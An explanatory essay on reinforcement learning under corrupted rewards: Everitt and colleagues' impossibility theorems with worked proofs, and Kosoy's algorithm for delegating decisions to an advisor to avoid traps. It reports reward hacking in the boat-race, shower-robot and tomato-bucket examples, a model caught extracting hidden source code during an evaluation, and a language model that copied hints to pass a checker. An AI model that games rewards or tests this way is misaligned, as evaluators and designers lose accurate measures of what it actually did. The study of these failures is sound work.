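# Delegation as a defense against corrupted rewards and corrupted states

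## Rewards that mislead a learner without its knowing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the learner receives as it acts. The designers choose this number so that a high total should mean the learner has done what they wanted.

A learner trained on rewards depends on those rewards being correct. A sensor may fail, the program that computes the reward may contain a bug, or someone may deceive the person who assigns it. The learner can then collect a great deal of reward while doing nothing useful, and it may be unable to detect the fault from its own experience. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized this problem and proved that, without further assumptions, a learner that has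 only its own rewards as evidence cannot solve it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studied a learner that can avoid irreversible mistakes by delegating some of its decisions to an advisor. This kind of delegation is also a candidate defense against faulty rewards.

### States, actions and regret

The standard model of a learner in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. In each round, the world is in one of a finite number of states, the learner picks one of a finite number of actions, and the world moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Each state carries a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that takes what the learner has seen so far and returns an action, or probabilities over several actions.

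Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two levers. The left lever opens a door to a room on the left, and the right lever opens a door to a room on the right. Once the robot goes through a door, it locks permanently behind the robot. The reward in each round is 0 in the hall, 1 in the left room, and 0 in the right room. This environment has three states and only one choice that matters, so the two obvious policies are to pull left and to pull right.

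To compare policies over an endless run of rounds, one needs a single number for each run. Kosoy gets it with a discount factor, written γ, which is a number a little below 1. Each round's reward counts γ times as much as the reward of the round before. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards in successive rounds, the value of the run is

(1 − γ) × (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

The factor 1 − γ at the front only rescales the sum so that a learner that earns 1 in every round scores 1. For the robot in the hall, pulling left gives a value of γ and pulling right gives 0. With γ at 0.9, the learner in effect plans about ten rounds ahead, and with γ at 0.99, about a hundred.

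Regret is how much less reward a learner gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start. Pulling left has a regret of 0, pulling right γ, and tossing a coin γ/2 on average. Everitt and colleagues define regret similarly, but use an undiscounted sum of rewards up to some time t. Under either definition, a learner counts as having learned its environment if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the planning horizon grows.

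Some mistakes are acceptable under this standard. If the doors in the example stay open, the robot can try the right room first, walk back and then go left, losing two rounds. Its value is then γ³ instead of γ, so with γ at 0.99 its regret is about 0.02, and the regret shrinks further as γ approaches 1. If the doors lock, the same first choice leads to a regret of 0.99, and raising γ does not reduce it.

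### True reward and observed reward

In the hall, the robot receives the number its designers meant it to receive. Everitt and colleagues drop that assumption and distinguish the true reward, which is how good a state is by the designers' intention, from the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives.

One of their examples is a house robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. It receives the maximum reward for as long as it stands there, but the house gets no cleaner, so the true reward is small or zero.

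Something similar to the hypothetical shower robot happened in a video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that points would track the informal aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Everitt and colleagues rate the true reward of this behavior as very low because the boat loses the race.

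Anyone who watches the boat sees the problem at once. The agent had only the points to learn from.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, builds this separation into its tests. Each environment gives the agent a reward, but evaluators score the agent with a separate performance function that it never observes. The performance function covers the task as well as safety, so an agent that does nothing may score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. Similarly, a learner that refuses to act because its rewards might be wrong avoids corruption but may still have large regret when measured by true reward.

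A similar gap can appear in a test score, which is used to measure a system rather than train it. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task (in human working time) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. It caught the model cheating on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of its figures robust.

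### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

Everitt and colleagues turn the split between the two rewards into a formal object, the corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has the following parts:

- a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action;
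- a true reward function Ṙ, which assigns a true reward to every state;
- a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward.

The observed reward in state s is R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state, a dot marks a true quantity, and a hat marks an observed one. In an uncorrupt state, the corruption function returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns 1 for any input.

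A state is corrupt when the learner cannot rely on the reward signal there, even if the observed reward happens to be correct. If the designers happened to value standing in the shower at 1, the sensor's reading of 1 would be correct. But the sensor would deliver 1 there whatever the designers valued, so the reading carries no information about what they want.

The learner sees its current state and the observed reward, but not the true reward or the corruption function, both of which stay fixed throughout. It starts with only a class of candidate environments, one of which is real. Each candidate is a hypothesis about how the state changes, what the true rewards are and which states distort them. Regret is measured only in true reward. Since the learner does not know which hypothesis is correct, Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across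 the candidate environments.

In a variant of the two-lever example, the hall and the locking doors stay the same, but both rooms now give an observed reward of 1. The true reward is also 1 in one room but 0 in the other, where a short circuit makes the observed reward 1. The robot has two hypotheses, "the left room is corrupt" and "the right room is corrupt". Under either hypothesis, it observes 0 in the hall and then 1 in every later round, whichever lever it pulls. A robot that always pulls left has a regret of 0 if the right room is corrupt and γ if the left room is, and it could not learn which room is corrupt even after a million rounds in the left room.

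### Noise, traps and rewards that are wrong everywhere

Reinforcement learning has long coped with noisy rewards. Suppose a state has a true reward of 0.5 and the sensor there reads 0 or 1 at random, with equal odds. After ten thousand visits, the average reading will very probably be within about 0.01 of the true reward, because the errors cancel. But every visit to the shower produces a reading of 1, so the average there settles just as firmly on the wrong number. The error can also be large. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward differ by at most a small amount, but they point out that all of their own examples violate this.

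Corruption is also different from a trap, which is a state in which a learner has permanently lost most of the long-run value it could have attained. In Kosoy's example, a learner gets a reward of 1 each round as long as it takes one action, but if it ever takes the other, it enters a state where the reward is 0 forever. The right-hand room in the first version of the levers is this kind of trap, but it isn't corrupt. The robot correctly observes a reward of 0 there, though only after it is too late to avoid the trap.

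A learner that maximizes observed reward can lose as much true reward in a corrupt state it is free to leave as in one that traps it. Everitt and colleagues ran an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles in which the learner could leave any tile at any time. One tile was a goal with a true reward of 0.9. Another was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In this experiment, it acted at random one time in ten. After a million rounds, its observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward averaged less than 0.01. Adding goal tiles hardly helped, and with four of them the true reward was still about 0.01. The learner's estimates favored staying on the corrupt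 tile, even though it could have left for a tile with a true reward of 0.9.

A state can also both distort the reward and trap the learner, as the bad room does in the second version of the levers. This is the hardest combination, because learners usually find out about an unfamiliar state by exploring it. Here one visit is enough to lock the robot in, and the distorted reward does not reveal the mistake afterwards.

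A reward function can also be wrong everywhere. Designers might reward a cleaning robot for the noise of its motor, believing that a noisy robot is a busy one. The formal definition allows this, since it lets the corruption function distort every state. But the idea of a corrupt state then loses most of its use, because it is meant to identify states that a learner should avoid, and that only makes sense if the reward is reliable elsewhere.

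The boat race is a borderline case. OpenAI presents it as a misspecified reward function, which suggests that points were the wrong thing to reward. Everitt and colleagues describe it as a local fault, in which the observed and true rewards agree on most courses the boat could take but differ in the lagoon. Both descriptions fit what happened, but only the second leaves a large region where the learner can use the reward, because more points there do mean better racing.

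### What else can go wrong besides the reward

In the shower example the fault lies in the reward signal, but it can also lie in what the learner perceives. In one of the gridworld environments, which *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses to test language model agents, the agent's job is to water tomato plants. It can instead use a bucket to alter its own observations so that all the tomatoes appear watered. The reward function can then be sound and still produce a false total, because the observations it receives are false. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs.

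The 2017 model can represent the inflated reward, but it assumes that the learner always receives an accurate signal about which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues' open questions include the case where that signal is corrupt and the case where the learner's actions change how the corruption works.

The advisor is the third thing that can fail. Kosoy's earlier essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* deals with a learner that does not know the reward and depends on an advisor who does. It names several ways a human advisor could stop providing good information: the channel that carries the person's input to the machine could be sabotaged, or the person could be manipulated or replaced by somebody or something else. A learner in such a state can still ask for help and will still get an answer. This matters for any remedy that relies on advice, since the advice may fail in the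 same states as the reward. A corrupt state in the full sense is therefore one where the learner can no longer rely on the observed reward, and possibly not on its observations or its advisor either.

A learner that ignored every reward would have nothing to learn from, and doing nothing may forfeit most of the value it was built to produce. It has to act on some of the rewards it observes, even though false rewards can look exactly like true ones. The problem is how the learner can earn a high true reward when it cannot tell which observed rewards are true.

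## Why a learner that sees only its own rewards cannot succeed

Everitt and colleagues call their impossibility result a no-free-lunch theorem, after older optimization theorems showing that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

The theorem concerns a class of environments, written M, in which anything is possible. It contains every assignment of true rewards to states and every corruption function. Rewards lie on an evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Write Reg(M, π) for the worst-case regret of a policy π in this class. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every number of rounds t,

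Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × the highest value of Reg(M, π′) over all policies π′

Even the best policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy, so careful design can at most halve the worst-case regret of a deliberately bad learner.

The theorem holds however much memory or computing power the learner has, and it covers policies that choose at random. The bound holds for every t, so a longer run doesn't help either.

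### The mirror environment

The proof starts from any environment in the class, called μ, and constructs a second one that looks the same to the learner but has opposite true rewards. This is the mirror environment, written μ⁻. It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as μ, with two changes:

- the true reward of each state is Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s);
- the corruption function is C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x), so it first subtracts the true reward from 1 and then does whatever the original corruption function did.

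The two changes cancel out in the observed reward:

C⁻ₛ(Ṙ⁻(s)) = Cₛ(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the robot in the shower, which could bake cakes instead. The following numbers are made up.

| State | Observed reward in both | True reward in the original | True reward in the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

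In the original environment, the kitchen sensor works and the shower sensor always reads 1. In the mirror, the kitchen sensor is inverted, so a true reward of 0.2 produces a reading of 0.8. The shower sensor still always reads 1, but now that reading is correct. The robot gets the same readings in both environments, but it does badly in the original if it stands in the shower and badly in the mirror if it bakes cakes.

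The mirror environment always belongs to M, because M contains all reward functions and all corruption functions, and an evenly spaced grid that contains r also contains 1 − r. This step of the proof needs the assumption that anything is possible.

### From identical histories to the bound

A policy can respond only to what the learner has observed. In the first round, the learner sees the same state and reward in μ and μ⁻, so it chooses each action with the same probability in both. The transition probabilities are also the same, so each next state is as likely in μ as in μ⁻, and it gives the same observed reward in both. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so every history of states, actions and observed rewards has the same probability in μ and μ⁻.

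The true rewards behave very differently. Whatever state the learner is in, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so over t rounds they add up to t. If G(μ, π) is the expected total true reward of policy π in μ, then

G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Any true reward a policy gains in one environment by changing its behavior, it loses in the other.

Now let best(μ) and worst(μ) be the highest and lowest expected totals that any policy can get in μ. The policy that does worst in μ does best in the mirror, so best(μ⁻) = t − worst(μ). The regrets of π in the two environments are therefore

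- in μ: best(μ) − G(μ, π)
- in μ⁻: t − worst(μ) − G(μ⁻, π)

Adding the two regrets and replacing G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) with t leaves best(μ) − worst(μ), which does not depend on π. The larger regret must therefore be at least half of this difference, which is also the regret of the worst policy in μ. Choosing μ to be the environment where the difference is largest gives the theorem.

For example, suppose a run lasts ten rounds, and the best and worst possible totals in μ are 9 and 2. In the mirror they are 8 and 1. A policy that earns 6 in μ earns 4 in the mirror, so its regrets are 3 and 4. A policy that earns 9 in μ earns 1 in the mirror, so its regrets are 0 and 7. The two regrets always add up to 7, so no policy can bring the larger one below 3.5.

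Sometimes a learner cannot guarantee even half of the reward it could have earned. Suppose it must lock itself into one of three rooms that all give the same observed reward. Whatever probabilities it uses to choose, it enters at least one room no more than a third of the time. If that room has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0, the learner loses, on average, at least two thirds of what it could have earned.

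### The two-lever example

The robot in the hall shows the same thing on a small scale. Take the version in which both rooms give an observed reward of 1 but one of them is corrupt. Suppose that the hall, called s, now has a true and observed reward of 0.5, and that the robot may stay there for as long as it likes. The left lever, L, still leads irreversibly to the left room, x, and the right lever, R, to the right room, y. The two hypotheses are:

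- Hypothesis 1: x is genuine, with a true reward of 1, and y is corrupt, with a true reward of 0.
- Hypothesis 2: y is genuine, with a true reward of 1, and x is corrupt, with a true reward of 0.

This illustrative calculation uses Kosoy's discounted value, with γ at 0.99, and does not come from Everitt and colleagues. A robot that knew which room was genuine would collect 0.5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a value of 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.995. If it went straight to the corrupt room, its value would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

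| Policy | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Pull L at once | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Pull R at once | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Toss a fair coin, then pull | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

No other policy has a worst-case regret below 0.495, so the robot can do no better than never touching a lever. The robot observes the same things under both hypotheses, so it behaves the same way under both. In the hall, its true reward is 0.5 under each hypothesis. In either room, it is 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. Its true reward therefore averages 0.5 across the hypotheses in every round, so every policy has an average value of 0.5. Since the optimum is 0.995 under both hypotheses, the average regret is 0.495, and the worst-case regret is at least that high.

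Prior knowledge can still help. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that x is genuine, pulling L has an expected regret of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, which is a good bet if the 0.9 is well founded. But the robot cannot refine the 0.9 through experience, because both hypotheses predict the same readings.

The true rewards under hypothesis 2 are 1 minus the true rewards under hypothesis 1, as in a mirror environment. But the theorem's proof can require a mirror in which almost every sensor is inverted, while each hypothesis here has only one faulty sensor. Even if the designers guaranteed that the reward in the hall is genuine and that at most one room is corrupt, the robot would be no better off. It needs evidence from a source other than its own rewards, such as an advisor who pulls only the good lever.

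### Few corrupt states and no traps

Much of the harm in the two-lever example comes from the locking doors. One might hope that a learner would do well if it could leave a bad state, and if most states were both uncorrupt and good. The second negative result of Everitt and colleagues, which they number Theorem 16, grants the learner all of this:

- The designers have made some states safe, meaning certainly uncorrupt. Of the remaining states, which are called risky, at most q are corrupt.
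- The learner can reach any state from any other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. For any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real environments rarely let a learner move this freely. They assume this freedom partly because it makes a negative result stronger.

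A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. One such learner maximizes expected observed reward. Another maximizes expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. The second looks much safer, because a reading known to be false adds nothing to its objective. It would avoid a state if the evidence showed that the state was probably corrupt and had a low true reward.

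The theorem shows that both learners can fail almost completely. If n is the number of risky states and 2 ≤ q ≤ n, there is a class of environments that satisfies all the assumptions but in which both learners' worst-case regret per round tends to 1 − 1/n. True rewards in this class range from 1/n to 1, so no larger regret per round is possible.

The proof is easiest to follow with ten risky states, whose observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Suppose the learner visits them all, calculates that the state with an observed reward of 1 has the highest expected true reward, and goes back there to stay. In another environment in the class, the observed rewards are the same, but that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The other eight observed rewards are correct, so only two states are corrupt, and high rewards are still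 common. Because the learner observes the same rewards in both environments, it settles in the same state and earns 0.1 per round, although a state with a true reward of 1 is a single step away. Its regret is 0.9 per round for as long as it runs.

Distrusting high readings doesn't help the learner, because whatever observed reward it ends up favoring, some environment in the class attaches that reward to a state with a true reward of 1/n. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with ten states, of which the sixth looks best to the learner. The bad environment is then one in which the sixth state has the lowest true reward. If the learner instead favored the state with the lowest reading, the bad environment would be one in which that reading is correct.

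Making corruption rarer does not lower the bound. If the number of risky states grows from 10 to 100 and two are still corrupt, the corrupt fraction falls from 20 percent to 2 percent, but the worst-case regret per round rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

For the learner that maximizes true reward, the theorem assumes that in at least one environment in the class, the learner's starting probabilities lead it to rank one state strictly above all the others once it has seen every state. Everitt and colleagues note that almost all choices of starting probabilities meet this condition, though some very uniform ones may not. The theorem needs no such condition for the learner that maximizes observed reward, because the proof can use environments where a single state has an observed reward of 1.

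### Self-observation

In Theorem 16, the learner can visit every state as often as it likes, yet it never discovers the fault. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to a feature of ordinary reinforcement learning that they call self-observation, meaning the learner sees a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot learns about the reward for standing in the shower only from a sensor that is short-circuited whenever the robot stands there. If a corrupt state has an inflated reward, the learner has no observation from elsewhere to check it against.

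Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The learner observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and knows that at most one of them is corrupt. There are four possible pairs of true rewards:

- (0, 1), if neither state is corrupt;
- (0, 0), if the second state is corrupt;
- (1, 1), if the first state is corrupt;
- (1, 0), which would require both to be corrupt.

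Knowing that at most one state is corrupt rules out only the last pair. The learner still can't tell whether the second state is worth 1 or 0, and revisiting it gives no new information. Decoupled feedback, which lets a learner learn about one state's reward from another state, is one way to get an independent check.

The tomato-watering environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* raises the same difficulty for observations. The paper asks how an agent that uses the bucket is supposed to know that it hasn't found an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. A person can tell because they know what buckets and sprinklers do. The agent sees only watered tomatoes and a high reward, and it would see the same if there were a sprinkler.

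### The same problem in language models

Developers now train language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An automated checker, such as a set of tests for code, accepts or rejects each answer, and the model gets a reward of 1 for each accepted answer. A checker can accept a wrong answer, for instance when code passes the tests but fails on inputs the tests don't cover.

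Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved impossibility results for this setting that closely resemble the mirror argument. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer, so it can err only by accepting wrong ones. This is a much narrower kind of corruption than Theorem 11 allows, and it involves no inverted sensors. Even so, the training record, which includes all the prompts, answers and verdicts as well as the model's parameters and gradients, has the same distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. A program that searches the record for signs of accepted wrong answers will therefore report them just as often when there are none.

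A learner can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. Moya and colleagues also showed that no adjustment to the training based on this record alone can guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing correct ones. This is because the answers that are correct in one possible version of the truth are incorrect in another, so an adjustment that suppresses wrong answers in the first suppresses correct answers in the second.

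The researchers tested this by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The reward came from a checker that looked only at the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier part wrong, so the model could get the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were correct. When the researchers also used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, 95.2 percent of the test answers were correct.

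The experiment was designed to make this failure likely, since every prompt offered a wrong answer that would pass. The proofs also exclude prior knowledge of what correct answers look like, which people often have in practice. A programmer who reads the accepted code may see that it is wrong, but only because of such knowledge. In the formal setting, any accepted answer could be correct or incorrect, so reading it doesn't show which.

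### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems by Everitt and colleagues concern the worst case in a class of environments, so how much they matter in practice depends on which environments belong in the class. Theorem 11 covers a class that includes every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because observed reward then has effectively no connection to true reward. Engineers who test a sensor in the laboratory can rule out many of the environments in this class, including those in which that sensor is inverted. The theorem doesn't imply that a learner will fail in the environment it faces. If no state is corrupt, for example, maximizing observed reward is the right thing to do.

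A different kind of corruption, which replaces the reward in each round with a fixed probability ε below one half, is much easier to deal with. Maity and Mitra (2025) studied this case in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, where an adversary can choose any number as the replacement. Their algorithm collects the rewards for each action in each state, discards the most extreme ones and averages the rest. After T rounds, the error in its estimates of long-run reward is of order 1/√T plus a remainder of order √ε, and they prove that no method can avoid a remainder of that order. A model in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the observed next state be false with a fixed probability.

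Maity and Mitra's positive result does not contradict Theorem 11. In their model, corruption occurs independently in each round, so on average most of the rewards from any state are genuine and the learner can compare them with the false ones, whereas every reward in the shower is false. Maity and Mitra also assume that the learner keeps returning to every state, which the locking doors in the two-lever example prevent.

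The worst case in Theorem 16 can arise without an adversary, although the proof constructs it by putting the corruption where the learner will settle. If two faults fell at random among 100 states, independently of the observed rewards, the state the learner favored would be corrupt only 2 percent of the time. But faults are often related to the observed rewards. A fault that inflates the reward will attract any learner that maximizes observed reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states are precisely the ones the learner prefers.

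This defense of the worst case is weaker for the learner that treats reward as evidence. If such a learner knows that faulty sensors tend to read 1, it can discount readings of 1. By definition, it also gets the highest expected true reward of any policy under its own starting probabilities. It fails badly in environments to which it initially gave too little probability. Theorem 16 shows that such environments can exist even when corruption is rare, but not how often they occur. The theorem also does not cover every learner. Under the same assumptions, a learner that picks at random among the states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilization, can have a much lower worst-case regret.

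Both theorems also assume that the learner observes only its states, its actions and its own rewards. Information from a person could help it tell a genuine reward from a false one, but this too requires assumptions. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) presents a no-free-lunch theorem for learners that infer rewards by watching what people do. People's behavior depends on both what they want and how they plan, and the learner knows neither. Someone who pulls the left lever may want what is in the left room, or may want what is in the right room and be mistaken about the levers. To learn about rewards from an advisor's choices, the learner has to assume something about how the advisor chooses.

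## How a learner hands decisions to an advisor to avoid irreversible mistakes

An advisor can help even when the observed reward always equals the true reward. Kosoy's 2019 paper deals with this simpler problem, where the danger comes from traps.

### Two actions and a trap

In Kosoy's two-action example of a trap, action a keeps earning a reward of 1, while action b leads to a reward of 0 forever. Kosoy compares this environment with a second one that is identical except that a and b are swapped. Before its first action, the learner cannot determine from its observations which environment it is in.

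Suppose the learner takes b first with probability p. Its regret is then at least pγ in the original environment and at least (1 − p)γ in the swapped one. The larger of these bounds is at least γ/2, which is 0.495 when γ is 0.99. The learner finds out which environment it is in one round later, but by then it may have nothing left to gain. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the same puzzle "Heaven or Hell". An agent cannot neglect an untried action, because it might lead to paradise, but trying it risks disaster.

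According to Kosoy, most earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the learner to its starting state after each one or excuse the damage it did in earlier ones. If earlier damage is excused, a learner stuck in a trap counts as successful as long as it does as well as possible from there. Algorithms built to these standards typically explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. This makes them unsuitable for controlling a single spacecraft when no simulation captures everything it will encounter.

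A lone learner discovers a trap only after falling into it, and it may never discover corruption. If someone returned the learner to the start after each mistake, it would need only one mistake to identify the fatal action. Resets would not reveal the corruption in the two-lever example, because the robot would read 1 in both rooms however many times it was returned to the hall. Protecting a learner from traps therefore only requires giving it information earlier, while protecting it from corruption requires information that its rewards may never contain.

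### Delegation and the sane advisor

Kosoy argues that no learner can avoid unknown traps without prior knowledge of its environment. For any task that a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, but getting it into the program is hard because it is often intuitive and difficult to write down formally. Kosoy therefore lets the learner call on a person while it runs.

In each round, the learner either takes an ordinary action or delegates, which Kosoy writes as the special action ⊥. If it delegates, the advisor chooses an ordinary action, which affects the world as if the learner had taken it. The learner then observes the advisor's action, the next state, and that state's reward. It gets no explanation and doesn't find out what the advisor would have done in other states. Clouse called this setting "ask for help". Kosoy traces it to a 1997 technical report with the same title as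 Clouse's 1996 dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, and knew of no earlier proof of a regret bound for it.

Such a proof needs an assumption about the advisor. Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane, where ε is a small positive number, if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value. Formally, every action it might take is among those that preserve the highest attainable value in the limit as γ approaches 1.
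- It takes some optimal action with a probability greater than ε. An optimal action here is one that remains best for every γ close enough to 1.

Temporary losses don't affect the limit in the first condition, so a sane advisor is allowed to take a wrong turn that wastes ten rounds. But it must have no chance of entering a trap, not even one in a million.

The definition therefore requires the advisor to always avoid traps, but requires very little else of it. If an environment has ten actions and all are harmless, an advisor that picks among them at random is sane for any ε below 0.1. Kosoy points out that a learner that always delegated to this advisor would have regret that does not shrink as γ approaches 1. The learner has to use the advisor to find out what is safe and then do better than the advisor.

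### The algorithm

Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, one of which is correct. Each hypothesis describes how the environment responds to actions and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. In every hypothesis, the advisor is sane for the environment described, so the learner can infer that any action the advisor takes is not a trap.

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling, a standard method in which the learner acts for a while as if one hypothesis, drawn at random according to its current beliefs, were true. It works as follows:

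1. Give each of the N hypotheses a probability of 1/N.
2. At the start of each stretch of T rounds, draw a hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
3. In each round, find the best action under the drawn hypothesis, choosing one that its advisor would take with a probability above ε.
4. Take that action if the advisor has a positive probability of taking it under every hypothesis that still has a positive probability. Otherwise, delegate.
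5. Observe the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
6. Drop every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

If step 6 removes the drawn hypothesis partway through a stretch, the learner takes any action that passes the test in step 4 for the rest of that stretch, and delegates when none does.

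The test in step 4 keeps the learner out of traps as long as the correct hypothesis is still on the list. If an action passes, the real advisor might take it in this state, and since a sane advisor never enters a trap, the action is safe. The learner need not have seen the advisor take the action, or even have been in that state before, because each hypothesis covers every state, so evidence from one state can rule out a hypothesis everywhere. The test can also reject a safe action, but then the learner only delegates once more than it needed to.

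### The algorithm on the two-action example

Kosoy's example has two hypotheses, each starting with a probability of one half. Under hypothesis 1, action b is the trap, so a sane advisor always takes action a. Under hypothesis 2, action a is the trap, so a sane advisor always takes action b.

Suppose hypothesis 1 is correct but the learner draws hypothesis 2, under which the best action is b. The advisor would never take b under hypothesis 1, so b fails the test and the learner delegates. The advisor takes a, which is impossible under hypothesis 2, so the probability of hypothesis 2 falls to 0. From then on, a passes the test in every round and the learner takes it alone. One delegation reduces the regret from at least 0.495 to 0.

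A real advisor would rarely be so decisive, so suppose there is a third action, idling, which is always safe. It earns a reward of 0.5 in the following round, after which the learner has the same choice again. The advisor idles nine times out of ten and otherwise takes the good action. (This extension and its numbers are illustrative, not Kosoy's.) The advisor is equally likely to idle under both hypotheses, so the learner learns nothing when the advisor idles. The learner keeps delegating until the advisor takes the good action, on average on the tenth delegation, and takes that action itself in every later round. Its regret is about 0.041 with γ at 0.99 and about 0.0045 with γ at 0.999. If it delegated in every round, its regret would be about 0.45 in both cases. Without an advisor, no policy could guarantee a regret below 0.495 with γ at 0.99.

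### Dropping unlikely hypotheses

The threshold η played no part so far, because a single action by the advisor refuted the wrong hypothesis outright. Often the evidence only accumulates. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, under which a and b are both traps and the advisor always idles. The probabilities of the advisor's actions are then:

| Hypothesis | Takes a | Takes b | Idles |
|---|---|---|---|
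| 1: only b is a trap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2: only a is a trap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3: both are traps | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the learner draws hypothesis 3, it can idle without asking, because the advisor might idle under all three hypotheses. When it draws hypothesis 1 or 2, it delegates. Each time the advisor then idles, hypotheses 1 and 2 become a little less likely. With η at 0.01, both fall below the threshold after the advisor has idled on 44 delegations in a row. The learner then stops asking and idles permanently, which is the best policy if hypothesis 3 is correct.

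If hypothesis 1 is correct, the advisor still has just under a 1 percent chance of idling 44 times in a row. If that happens, the learner drops the correct hypothesis and gets half the reward it could have had. It could do worse in a more dangerous environment, because the safety rule protects it only while the correct hypothesis is on the list. Kosoy proves that the chance of dropping the correct hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most about η(N − 1), which is 2 percent here.

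Kosoy accepts this risk because without a threshold, a hypothesis could block an action no matter how improbable the hypothesis had become. The threshold also keeps the number of delegations small. Kosoy measures the learner's uncertainty by its entropy, which starts at ln N and cannot fall below 0. When the learner delegates because an action failed the test, the advisor takes that action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis and with probability 0 under at least one other hypothesis on the learner's list. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so watching the advisor reduces the entropy by at least order ηε on average. A similar argument covers the case where the learner has dropped the drawn hypothesis and no action passes. The expected number of delegations over the whole endless run is therefore at most of order ln N / (ηε).

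This bound can be very loose. For the three hypotheses in the table, the exact formula in Kosoy's proof gives about 2,900 delegations, but the learner can never make more than 44.

### The regret bound

The choice of η and T involves a compromise. Kosoy's bound on the average regret across the hypotheses has four parts, which depend on γ, η and T as follows:

- η, for the chance of dropping the correct hypothesis;
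- 1/T, for the losses when the learner changes plans between stretches;
- the square root of (1 − γ)T/η, for the time it spends following wrong hypotheses;
- (1 − γ)T/η², for the stretches in which it delegates.

With longer stretches, the learner changes plans less often but follows each wrong hypothesis for longer. A lower threshold protects the correct hypothesis but requires more delegations. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four parts shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4).

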